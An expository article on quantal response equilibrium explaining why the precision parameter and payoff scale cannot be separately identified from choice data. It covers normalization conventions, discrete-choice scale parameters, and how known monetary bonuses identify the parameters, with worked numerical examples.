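# Why payoff scale and precision are confounded in quantal response estimation

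## Noisy choice in games and the precision parameter

Quantal response models are statistical models of choice in which people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The idea comes from experimental psychology. Subjects judging which of two lights was brighter, or which of two sounds was louder, rarely erred when the difference was large and came close to guessing when it was small. Economists replaced brightness and loudness with expected payoffs, and *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the approach to games, where an action's payoff depends on what other people do.

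In the most common version of these models, a single number, the precision (λ), sets how strongly choice follows payoff. This number enters the model only as a multiplier of payoffs, so its size means little without a fixed unit of payoff. A noisy player with high stakes can therefore produce the same data as a precise player with low stakes. Researchers nevertheless often treat λ, which they estimate from observed play, as a measure of how close players come to perfect rationality.

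### Expected payoffs and Nash equilibrium

Two players, Row and Column, play a game in which they move at the same time. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell below gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row does well when the players choose Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column does well otherwise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. Row plays Up with probability p, and Column plays Left with probability q. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the other player's actions. Up therefore gives Row an expected payoff of 2q, and Down gives 1 − q. Left gives Column 1 − p, and Right gives p.

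A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player could gain by changing only their own. No cell of this table qualifies, since in every cell one player would gain by switching. Both players must therefore randomize, and a player who maximizes expected payoff will randomize only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Row is indifferent when 2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3. Column is indifferent when 1 − p = p, which gives p = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a third of the time. Each player's payoffs therefore determine the other player's probabilities.

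Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by 10 changes Row's condition to 20q = 10(1 − q), so q is still 1/3. The same holds in any game and for any positive constant, because a player looking for the best action only needs to know which expected payoff is larger, and a positive multiplier changes the size of the difference between two payoffs but not its sign. The constant is called the payoff scale, and Nash equilibrium does not depend on it. (Multiplying a single payoff can change the equilibrium: replacing Row's 2 with 4 lowers q to 1/5.) Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe a Nash player's choice as "independent of the magnitude of the payoff difference".

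Laboratory subjects, by contrast, respond to the size of payoff differences, and they sometimes take actions that are worse whatever the other player does. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which subjects still cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time in the later rounds, although defecting always paid more. Such choices are awkward for statistical work as well as for the theory, because if a model gives an action probability zero and one subject takes it once, the model assigns the whole data set probability zero.

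### The logit choice rule

The logit choice rule replaces the sharp best response with a smooth one. For two actions with expected payoffs u₁ and u₂, the probability of the first is

P₁ = exp(λu₁) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(u₁ − u₂))].

With more actions the denominator gains a term for each. Dividing P₁ by P₂ and taking the logarithm gives a simpler expression, the log-odds:

log(P₁/P₂) = λ(u₁ − u₂).

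Suppose the first action is better by one unit of payoff. A player with λ = 0.2 chooses it 55 percent of the time, a player with λ = 1 chooses it 73 percent of the time, and a player with λ = 2 chooses it 88 percent of the time. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and the player picks every action equally often. As λ grows without limit, the player approaches a best response. The left side of the log-odds equation has no unit, so λ must be measured per unit of payoff, which means per dollar if payoffs are in dollars and per cent if they are in cents. Some papers use the inverse, 1/λ, called the temperature, which is the error parameter μ in the 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues.

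An older rule, proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, makes the probability of an action equal to its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't work when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities even though it makes no strategic difference. The logit rule avoids both problems because it depends only on differences in payoff. However, a constant that multiplies every payoff cancels out under Luce's rule but not under the logit rule.

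The logit rule can look like an arbitrary formula, but it follows from a fairly simple account of error. Suppose the player perceives each expected payoff with a disturbance added, so that the first action appears to be worth u₁ + ε₁/λ and the second u₂ + ε₂/λ, and then takes whichever appears better. The player chooses the first action when

ε₂ − ε₁ < λ(u₁ − u₂).

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent draws from the standard extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ), and let d = λ(u₁ − u₂). If ε₁ = x, the first action is chosen with probability exp(−e⁻ˣe⁻ᵈ). The overall probability is the average of this over x, using the density e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ). The substitution t = e⁻ˣ turns the average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) over positive t, which is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), the logit rule.

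In this derivation, λ sets the size of the errors. Each ε has variance π²/6 (here π is the circle constant), so the disturbance ε/λ has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, in the same units as the payoffs. Doubling λ halves the typical error. The standard deviation of the errors is proportional to 1/λ, not their variance, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) write in a footnote to *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The errors may be mistakes in calculating what an action is worth, or real influences on the player's utility that the researcher has left out of the model.

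### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the logit rule cannot be applied to one player at a time, because Row's expected payoffs depend on how often Column plays Left, which in turn depends on how often Row plays Up. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds noisily to the actual probabilities of the others. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that if we compute expected payoffs from these probabilities and apply the choice rule, we get the same probabilities back.

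In the game above, Up beats Down by 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, and Left beats Right by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. A logit QRE therefore satisfies

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(3q − 1))] and q = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))].

These equations can't be solved in closed form, but at λ = 1 repeated substitution converges to a solution. We start with Column playing Left half the time. Up is then better by 0.5, so the logit rule gives p = 0.622. At that p, Left is worse than Right by 0.245, so the rule gives q = 0.439. The next round starts by putting this q into Row's equation.

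| Round | Up (p) | Left (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.439 |
| 2 | 0.579 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
| 4 | 0.589 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| 6 | 0.590 | 0.455 |

In the QRE at λ = 1, the probability of Up is about 0.590 and the probability of Left is about 0.455. As a check, the log-odds of Up, ln(0.590/0.410), are about 0.365, which matches Up's expected payoff advantage of 3(0.455) − 1.

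Row plays Up more than half the time because Up carries the larger prize. This effect is absent from Nash equilibrium, where Row's payoffs do not affect Row's own probabilities. Column plays Left more often than the Nash frequency of one third because its responses are also noisy.

Substitution can fail to find the equilibrium. Here the error changes sign in each round and shrinks to a little over a third of its previous size, but once λ passes about 1.7, the error stops shrinking and the sequence does not converge. In *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, Bland and Turocy (2024) recommend starting instead at λ = 0, where the equilibrium is known to be uniform play, and following the curve of equilibria in small steps as λ changes.

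### Estimating precision when the payoffs are known

An experimenter who designs a game knows the payoff table and observes how often subjects take each action, so the only unknown in the logit QRE is λ. Experimenters usually estimate it by maximum likelihood, computing the equilibrium for each candidate value of λ and choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. For two actions, the log-likelihood is the number of times subjects took each action multiplied by the logarithm of its predicted probability, summed over both actions and both players.

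Suppose that in 1,000 plays of the game above Row chose Up 590 times and Column chose Left 455 times.

| λ | Predicted Up | Predicted Left | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1386 |
| 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.486 | −1370 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.455 | −1366 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.401 | −1372 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.350 | −1391 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.333 | −1414 |

The likelihood is highest at λ = 1 because the counts match the equilibrium at that value. Both players' choices are needed to identify λ, because the predicted frequency of Up rises and then falls as λ grows, passing through 0.590 a second time near λ = 2.8. Column's choices rule out this second value, at which Left would have a probability of only 0.377.

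Real data fit the model less closely. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated one of McKelvey and Palfrey's original estimates, for an experiment by Jack Ochs on the same game with Row's payoff of 2 replaced by 4. In the first 16 rounds, subjects chose Up 52.7 percent of the time and Left 36.6 percent. The best-fitting λ was 1.846, with payoffs in 1982 US cents. In the equilibrium at that λ, Row chooses Up 61.6 percent of the time and Column chooses Left 38.3 percent. Both players were fitted with the same λ, and the fit was much closer for Column than for Row.

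In 2005, Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut that avoids solving for an equilibrium. The researcher calculates each action's expected payoff from the other player's observed choice frequencies, then fits the logit rule to those fixed payoffs. On the same 16 rounds, Turocy got 1.007 with this method, a little over half the equilibrium estimate. So an estimate of λ depends on the method as well as the behaviour, even when the payoffs are known.

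### Identification and normalization

A parameter such as λ is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, even if a given sample estimates it poorly. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two versions of a model observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all possible data, and call a model identifiable if no two distinct versions of it are observationally equivalent. A larger sample cannot help a researcher choose between equivalent versions.

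With known payoffs, λ is nearly always identified in a logit QRE. Bland and Turocy note that any equilibrium other than uniform play is consistent with exactly one value of λ. The exception is games such as ordinary matching pennies, where every win is worth the same amount. Uniform play is the equilibrium of these games at every λ, so we can't use players' choices to tell whether they are perfectly precise or choosing at random.

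A parameter can be identified and still be hard to estimate from a small sample, a problem that more data would solve. When Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays each from the Ochs game with λ set at 1.5, the equilibrium-based estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17 across samples.

Identification also depends on what the researcher assumes about the errors. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors need not be both independent and identically distributed across actions, a QRE can reproduce any pattern of play in which every action has positive probability. In an example from the 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues, one option is worth 1 and another 2. The worse option has an error of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and the better one has no error. Both errors average zero, yet the player picks the worse option nine times in ten. The logit model excludes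 such cases by assumption, so the reliability of an estimate of λ depends on that assumption.

When two sets of parameter values imply the same model, researchers often adopt a normalization, a convention or assumption that picks one set by fixing a unit. Statistical software does this routinely. Multiplying all utilities and errors by the same positive number changes no choices, and SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes logit models in which the error variance is set at π²/6. The coefficients then measure utility relative to the size of the error. This is harmless for predicting choices, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in dollars or any other outside unit.

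All the estimates of λ above used a payoff table that the experimenter wrote. Even in a laboratory, the table lists money, and the experimenter does not observe how much a subject cares about it. Outside the laboratory, there may be no table. An observer who watched Row and Column play without knowing the payoffs could calculate Row's log-odds of 0.365, but could not obtain λ without a payoff difference to divide it by. The question is what the observer could learn about the payoffs and λ from watching unlimited play, and what they would have to know or assume to tell the two apart.

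## Why choices reveal only precision multiplied by payoff scale

An observer who sees only choices can learn λ multiplied by the payoff differences, but cannot learn either factor alone, because the logit rule contains them only as a product. Take a chooser with precision λ and payoffs u₁, u₂ and so on. Now take another chooser whose payoffs are all k times as large, for some positive k, and whose precision is λ/k. For any two actions, this other chooser's log-odds are

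(λ/k)(ku₁ − ku₂) = λ(u₁ − u₂),

exactly as for the original chooser. The log-odds of every pair of actions fix all the probabilities, since the probabilities must add up to one. Both choosers therefore take each action equally often, and no amount of data on these choices can tell them apart.

Rescaling payoffs and errors together changes no choices, whatever distribution the errors have, so the argument does not depend on the extreme-value errors behind the logit rule. *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Bunch, 1991) likewise starts from the fact that choices in the probit model, which has normally distributed errors, reveal only differences in utility and leave its scale undetermined.

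### The proof for games

In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' choices, so the proof needs one more step. Let player i have precision λᵢ and payoff table uᵢ, and let π stand for everyone's choice probabilities. These probabilities are a logit QRE if, for every player i and every pair of i's actions a and b,

log[πᵢ(a)/πᵢ(b)] = λᵢ[Uᵢ(a, π) − Uᵢ(b, π)],

where Uᵢ(a, π) is the expected payoff of a when the others play according to π. Since this is an average of entries in i's table, multiplying the table by kᵢ multiplies the average by kᵢ, whatever the others' probabilities are. Dividing λᵢ by kᵢ cancels this and leaves player i's equations as they were. The other players' equations contain neither λᵢ nor uᵢ, so they don't change either. With the same equations, the two games have the same solutions, even where there are several equilibria.

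Each player can have a different k, so a two-player game has two free scales. Bland and Turocy prove the case in which all players share one λ and one multiplier.

Suppose we double every payoff in Row and Column's game and leave λ at 1. Up now beats Down by 6q − 2, and Left beats Right by 2 − 4p. These differences are twice the original ones, so the equilibrium is the same as in the original game at λ = 2. Row plays Up with probability 0.600, and Column plays Left with probability 0.401. An observer who sees these frequencies and knows the payoffs only up to scale cannot tell whether the payoffs are twice as large or the players twice as precise.

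Doubling the payoffs changes play here only because λ stays the same. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, consider this a problem for QRE because utility functions that differ only by a positive multiplier represent the same preferences in expected-utility theory but lead to different equilibria in QRE. They add that the model still makes sense if people play differently when the payoffs are larger. The problem goes away if λ changes with the unit of utility, as a price changes when it is quoted per pound instead of per kilogram. A value of λ then can't be interpreted without knowing the unit.

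### The ridge in the likelihood

Because of this ambiguity, the likelihood has no single peak. Suppose a researcher knows the proportions of the payoffs in Row and Column's game but not their scale, s. Row's large prize is worth 2s and every other prize is worth s. The table gives the log-likelihood of the same 1,000 plays as before for nine combinations of λ and s.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
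|---|---|---|---|
| **λ = 0.5** | −1377 | −1370 | −1366 |
| **λ = 1** | −1370 | −1366 | −1372 |
| **λ = 2** | −1366 | −1372 | −1386 |

The log-likelihood reaches its maximum, −1366, wherever λs = 1, so it has a ridge of constant height along that curve. More data would make the sides of the ridge steeper, but its height would still be the same all along the curve. A program that searches for the maximum will stop wherever it reaches the ridge, so its answer depends on where it started. Standard errors are usually calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and they are unavailable here because there is no curvature along the ridge.

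A Bayesian researcher can still compute a posterior distribution. However, the data give every point on the ridge the same likelihood, so the prior alone determines how plausible these points are relative to one another. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the logarithms of λ and s are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Alice's prior medians are 1 for λ and 4 for s, while Bob's are 4 for λ and 1 for s. They then see unlimited data, which show that λs = 1.

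Both researchers' prior medians for λ and s multiply to 4, so the product has to fall by a factor of 4. Each researcher's priors for λ and s are equally wide, so each median falls by half of this on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2. Alice ends with a median λ of 0.5 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.125 to 2. Bob ends with a median of 2 and an interval from about 0.5 to 8. Their medians for λ still differ by a factor of 4, as they did at the start, even though both have seen the same unlimited data.

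Both posterior intervals are also narrower than the prior intervals, extending from their medians by a factor of 4 in each direction rather than about 7. They narrowed only because the data ruled out combinations of λ and s off the ridge, which doesn't identify λ. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend looking at the whole posterior distribution of a model's parameters, because a maximum likelihood estimate doesn't show how far a parameter could move without a large loss of accuracy. A joint plot of λ and s would show the ridge, which separate plots could hide.

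### Payoffs known, unknown and partly known

If the observer knows the payoffs, λ is nearly always identified in the unit used to measure them. Suppose a player's log-odds of choosing an action rise by 1 for every extra dime it pays. Then λ is 1 per dime, 10 per dollar, or 0.1 per penny, and all three numbers describe the same behaviour. Treating the dollar amounts as the payoffs assumes that a dollar is worth one unit of utility. If it is actually worth s units to the player, the estimate is λs, which measures the player's response to money rather than the size of the player's errors.

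If the observer knows nothing about the payoffs, a single equilibrium may not even reveal the products. Let a be Up's advantage over Down when Column plays Left, and b its advantage when Column plays Right. In the original game, a is 2 and b is −1, but our observer does not know this. At λ = 1, Column plays Left with probability 0.455 and Row's log-odds are 0.365, which gives one equation with two unknown products:

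0.455λa + 0.545λb = 0.365.

Suppose the observer also watches Row, with the same λ, play against someone who chooses Left 80 percent of the time. Row knows this, and Row's log-odds of Up are now 1.4. This gives another equation, 0.8λa + 0.2λb = 1.4, and together the two equations give λa = 2 and λb = −1. The observer then knows that a is twice the size of b and has the opposite sign, and can work out that Row is indifferent when Column plays Left a third of the time, which is Column's Nash equilibrium frequency. However, λ could still be any positive number, and watching Row against more opponents would not narrow this down.

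*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity using the temperature τ = 1/λ and unknown payoff parameters θ. If θ and τ explain the observed play, so do kθ and kτ for any positive k.

Often the observer knows part of the payoffs. Suppose a person cares about money and also dislikes unequal payments, so that their utility is the money they receive minus w times the gap between their own payment and another person's. The experimenter knows the payments but not w. The log-odds between two options are

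λ × (difference in own money) − λw × (difference in the gap).

Two choices are enough to separate λ from w. In the first, the chooser gets $12 and the other person $8, or they get $10 and $6 respectively. The gap is $4 either way, so only the chooser's extra $2 matters. If the chooser takes the $12 option 73 percent of the time, the log-odds are 1 and λ is 0.5 per dollar. In the second, the chooser gets $10 either way, while the other person gets $8 or $4. If the chooser takes the more equal option, where the gap is $4 smaller, 65 percent of the time, the log-odds are about 0.6. Then λw is 0.15 and w is 0.3, which means the chooser would give up 30 cents to reduce the gap by a dollar.

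The money term fixes the unit because the experimenter has assumed that a dollar of one's own money adds exactly 1 to utility. Transport economists do the same when they estimate what travellers would pay for a faster journey. They can estimate separate coefficients for time and cost and divide the first by the second, or write utility in money from the start and estimate the value of time directly. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that the two approaches give identical likelihoods, valuations and standard errors when the coefficients do not vary randomly between people.

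Hess also objects to calling the cost coefficient in the money version a "scale parameter", since it measures how much a unit of money matters to the traveller. Similarly, the λ of 0.5 per dollar above would be larger if the chooser either made smaller errors or cared more about both money and fairness. The estimate of w doesn't have this problem because the same factor multiplies both terms and cancels in the ratio.

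### Choosing a normalization

When no part of the payoffs is known, researchers pick a unit by convention. They can set λ to 1, set one payoff difference to 1, or treat the payoffs as a vector and set its length to 1. The table applies all three conventions to the products our observer recovered for Row, λa = 2 and λb = −1.

| Normalization | λ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
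| Length of (a, b) = 1 | 2.236 | 0.894 | −0.447 |

The three rows describe the same behaviour, but the conventions have different weaknesses. Setting λ to 1 always works, even for a player who chooses at random, whose payoff differences come out as zero. Bierlaire calls it the common choice in *Note on the scale parameter*. But the resulting payoffs are in units of the player's own noise, which is easy to forget when reading them as preferences.

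Setting a payoff difference to 1 makes the other payoffs easy to interpret, particularly if that difference is an amount of money. But the researcher has to know in advance that the difference is positive. If it is close to zero, small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the other estimates.

Setting the payoff vector's length to 1 does not single out one payoff or require the researcher to know any signs. However, λ then depends on what goes into the vector. Adding a third payoff difference, or measuring one component in cents instead of dollars, would change λ even if behaviour stayed the same. Virk and colleagues use this kind of constraint for zero-sum games and assume that the true length is known. They show that a wrong length leaves the direction of the payoff vector unchanged but distorts the estimated temperature in proportion.

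A researcher can set either λ or a to an arbitrary value, but not both. Setting both to 1 would force λa to be 1, which the data would contradict, because Row's behaviour shows that λa is 2. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, makes the same point about models that sort similar options into groups, such as bus and train under public transport. Each group has its own scale, and the researcher must fix exactly one of them, however many levels of grouping there are. The choice of which scale to fix implies nothing about behaviour. The data determine the other scales relative to the fixed one, because the same coefficients appear in different parts of the model.

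Any statement that holds in all three rows of the table does not depend on the choice of normalization. For example, the ratio of a to b is −2 in each row. Predictions don't depend on the normalization either, as long as the player's precision and payoffs stay the same. If Column started to play Left 60 percent of the time, Row's log-odds of Up would be 0.6(2) − 0.4(1) = 0.8 using the table's first row, or a probability of 69 percent. The other rows give the same answer.

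The normalization determines the level of λ, which is 1, 2 or 2.236 depending on the row, and it also affects comparisons of λ between people. Suppose Carol chooses the better of two options 73 percent of the time and Dan chooses it 88 percent of the time. Dan's log-odds are about twice Carol's. He may be twice as precise, or the difference between the options may matter twice as much to him. A researcher who sets λ to 1 for both people will conclude that the difference matters more to Dan, while one who sets the payoff difference to 1 for both will conclude that Dan is more precise. The data are the same, so only the normalization separates these conclusions. To choose between them, a researcher needs outside information, such as the effect of changing the payoffs by a known amount.

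### One λ for every player

Experimenters often fit a single λ to all the players in a game. If player i's true precision is λᵢ, and each unit of payoff in the table is worth sᵢ units of utility to that player, then choices reveal only the product λᵢsᵢ. Fitting a single λ therefore assumes that this product is the same for all players. Researchers who interpret the estimate as every player's precision also assume that a point or a dollar in the table is worth the same to everyone.

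Suppose Row plays Up 64.1 percent of the time and Column plays Left 43.0 percent of the time. Row's log-odds are 0.580, and Up's advantage in the table is 3(0.430) − 1 = 0.290, so Row's product of precision and payoff scale is 2. Column's log-odds are −0.282, and Left's advantage is 1 − 2(0.641) = −0.282, so Column's product is 1. If we assume a common λ but allow different payoff units, we conclude that Row cares twice as much about each point as Column does. If we assume common units instead, we conclude that Row is twice as precise.

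Real estimates also depend on the choice of payoff unit. McKelvey and Palfrey converted Jack Ochs's payoff table into 1982 cents before fitting a common λ. Bland and Turocy's account shows that this multiplied Row's payoffs by 0.2785 and Column's by 1.1141, so a point was worth four times as much to Column as to Row. With the same λ per 1982 cent for both players, the equilibrium that best fitted the first 16 rounds had Left at 38.3 percent and Up at 61.5 percent. With the same λ per point, the equilibrium with Left at 38.3 percent has Up at about 72.5 percent. Both versions assume equal precision, but their predictions for Up differ because one measures precision per cent of payoff and the other per point.

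A common λ makes the model easier to test. A game with two actions for each player produces two frequencies, and if each player has a separate λ, the model has two free parameters to fit them. It can then fit any frequencies for which each player chooses the better action more than half the time. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment on games of this kind by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber, who proposed a separate λ for each player because a common λ failed to fit their data. A failure of this kind shows that the product of precision and payoff scale differs between players, but not whether the players differ in precision or in how much they value the payoffs.

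### The scale parameter in discrete-choice econometrics

Econometricians met this problem in models of how individuals choose between products or ways to travel. These models predict choices from attributes such as price and quality, and each attribute has a taste coefficient that measures how much it matters. A scale parameter, the counterpart of λ, multiplies all the coefficients. Researchers usually set it to 1, so the coefficients they report are tastes multiplied by scale.

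This causes no trouble within a single group, but it does when researchers compare groups. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that coefficients from two data sets with different error variances will differ in size even if the underlying tastes are identical. They proposed a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in tastes.

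Such tests use the fact that a change of scale multiplies every coefficient by the same number. One example has three groups of customers who choose between appliances.

| Group | Coefficient on price (per dollar) | Coefficient on warranty (per year) | Value of a year's warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −0.5 | 1 | $2 |
| South | −1 | 2 | $2 |
| West | −1 | 1 | $1 |

Both of the South's coefficients are twice the North's, so a difference in scale can explain the whole gap between them. Customers in the two regions would pay the same for a warranty, and the South's larger price coefficient doesn't show that its customers are more sensitive to price. The West has the same price coefficient as the South but values the warranty half as much, and no change of scale can produce this difference. A researcher can fit North and South with one set of tastes and one relative scale, then check whether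 this fits as well as two separate models. The shared tastes identify the relative scale, but not either group's own scale.

Hess's paper on willingness to pay draws the same distinction for income. If a higher income only makes people less sensitive to cost, they will pay more for a faster journey. If income instead multiplies every coefficient by the same number, that number cancels out and the amount they will pay stays the same. The two models predict different choices, so researchers can use choice data to distinguish them.

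A difference in scale is harder to interpret. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that some researchers attribute much of the variation between consumers to scale, with all of a consumer's weights moving up or down together, and believe that choice is more random for some consumers than for others. This interpretation holds tastes fixed and lets the errors vary. If we hold the errors fixed instead, the same pattern means that some consumers care less about everything on offer.

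The first interpretation is more convincing when the attribute is physical. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes an experiment in which a subject repeatedly clicked on the redder of two boxes on a screen. Each box's red value is known, so the coefficient has a fixed unit, and errors in perception are a natural explanation for its size. However, the experiment had only one subject, and a product's appeal can't be measured independently in this way.

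Bierlaire points out that the scale parameter exists even though it is not identified, and that this matters when a researcher applies a model in a specific context. Suppose people in a survey choose one product over another 73 percent of the time, so the log-odds are 1. If the same people are hurried in a real shop and their errors are twice as large, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the share falls to 62 percent. Their tastes are the same in both places, but a forecast that applied the survey's coefficients to the shop would be 11 percentage points too high.

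## What multiplying payoffs shows and what adding a known amount shows

A researcher who can change the payoffs may be able to fix the unit by adding a known sum of money to one action's payoff. This separates the unknown payoff difference from λ, as long as λ stays the same. Multiplying the difference by a known number does not separate the two.

### Multiplying an unknown difference

Suppose Erin orders either coffee or tea every morning, and coffee is worth D more to her than tea. She orders coffee 69 percent of the time, so her log-odds of ordering it are λD = 0.8. A researcher can multiply D without knowing its value. If a coin toss after each order decides whether Erin gets her drink or nothing, both expected payoffs are halved, and so is the difference between them. Multiplying D by c changes the log-odds from λD to cλD. Here c is one half, so Erin's log-odds should fall to 0.4, and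 she should order coffee 60 percent of the time.

This prediction is the same for every λ and D whose product is the original 0.8, so the researcher can't use the coin toss to separate them, but can use it to test whether λ has stayed constant. If Erin orders coffee 65 percent of the time instead, her log-odds are about 0.6, and λ must be 1.5 times as high with the coin toss as without it. The researcher learns the ratio of the two values of λ, but not either value.

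Precision could also be inversely proportional to the stakes. Since λ/c times cD is λD, Erin would then order coffee 69 percent of the time at any stakes. Multiplying the payoffs also wouldn't change the choice probabilities of someone who followed Luce's rule, which depends only on the ratios of payoffs.

### Adding a known sum

Suppose the researcher drops the coin toss and pays Erin $2 each time she orders coffee. Her log-odds become λ(D + 2). She now orders coffee 86 percent of the time, so her log-odds have risen from 0.8 to 1.8. The $2 raised them by 1.0, so λ is 0.5 per dollar. Dividing the original 0.8 by 0.5 gives D = $1.60. The figures are invented, but the method follows from the logit rule.

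The table compares three pairs of λ and D that fit Erin's original behaviour equally well.

| λ per dollar | D | Original log-odds | With the coin toss | With the $2 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $3.20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | $1.60 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | $0.80 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Only the bonus distinguishes the three rows. Doubling D and halving λ would leave Erin's choices unchanged only if the bonus also doubled, but the researcher knows it is $2. The bonus must also depend on what she orders, because $2 paid every morning regardless of her order would leave her log-odds at 0.8.

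λ is hard to estimate if the bonus is too small or too large. With 500 orders in each condition, the standard error of λ is about 0.08 for a $2 bonus. For a 20-cent bonus it is about 0.7, which is larger than λ itself. With a $20 bonus, Erin would order tea about once in 50,000 mornings, so a sample of 500 would probably contain no tea orders and give no finite estimate of her log-odds.

A researcher who only wants to know D can look for the payment that makes Erin indifferent. If she gets $1.60 for ordering tea, her log-odds are zero whatever λ is. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a version for a player who always takes the better action. The payment at which this player switches actions reveals the payoff gap. They point out that this method fails for players who learn from experience, because past payments also affect their current choices.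 They instead treat the payments as a contest in which the payer tries to minimize the player's total reward and the player tries to maximize it. In equilibrium the payments exactly offset the differences in utility, so the average payments reveal those differences.

Their method works for any player who does about as well over time as the best single action would have done in hindsight. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to games with several moves in sequence, where the payer sees only the path that each play took. Both methods assume that payments add directly to utility, which sets the unit of utility, and neither estimates λ.

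### Surveys that name a price

Economists use known sums of money to value things that have no market price. In a closed-ended contingent valuation survey, each respondent says whether they would pay a stated price X, which varies between respondents. If the thing is worth D, the log-odds of a yes are λ(D − X). *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* uses the variation in X in data from recreational fishermen to estimate the standard deviation of the errors separately from the other coefficients. The logit models in the previous section could not do this because the researcher did not know any attribute's coefficient in advance.

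In *Comparing Models for Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Park and Loomis (1992) applied the method to 490 responses from deer hunters in California. The survey asked hunters whether they would still have made their latest trip if it had cost a randomly assigned amount more. The average hunter would have paid about $190 extra. The estimated temperature was about $114, so λ was about 0.0088 per dollar. By these estimates, an average hunter would have a 71 percent chance of accepting an extra $90 and a 29 percent chance of accepting an extra $290.

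This λ reflects more than how precisely hunters choose. Each hunter considered only one price, so the errors include any unmeasured differences in what the trips were worth. The hunters also answered a hypothetical question and paid nothing. The results can also depend on chance. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that value estimates are sensitive to which respondents happen to receive which amounts.

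Park and Loomis also estimated that an extra dollar lowered the log-odds by 0.010 for most hunters but by only 0.007 for members of hunting organizations, a difference just short of significance at the 5 percent level. They attribute it to money mattering less to members. They add that if hunters value money differently, their errors will also differ in size when the model measures them in dollars. A lower λ per dollar could therefore mean that members care less about money or that their answers are noisier.

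### When the opponent's play also changes

In a game, the effect of a bonus can depend on the opponent. As before, let a and b be Up's unknown advantages over Down when Column plays Left and Right respectively, and let q be the probability of Left. Row's log-odds of Up are

λb + qλ(a − b).

Now the experimenter adds a bonus of d to Row's payoff when the players choose Up and Left. Row collects it only if Column plays Left, so it adds λqd to the log-odds. Suppose three treatments give the following invented results.

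| Left (q) | Bonus (d) | Row's log-odds of Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | $2 | 1.0 |

Without a bonus, raising q by 0.2 raises the log-odds by 0.4, so λ(a − b) = 2. Putting this into the equation at q = 0.4 gives λb = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If Column played Left half the time and there were no bonus, Row's log-odds would therefore be −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. With the bonus they are 1.0, so the bonus adds 0.5. This increase equals λqd, and qd = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so λ is 0.5 per dollar. Then b = −$1 and a = $3.

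The experimenter has to measure q in the bonus treatment too, because a bonus for Row can change how Column plays. An experimenter who compared the bonus treatment with the one at q = 0.4 would attribute the whole 0.7 rise in Row's log-odds to the bonus and estimate λ as 0.7. Haile and colleagues note that raising an action's payoffs can even lower its expected payoff, because opponents react.

Changing q alone would not have determined the unit, as the previous section showed. With λ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, Row would behave exactly as before at every q.

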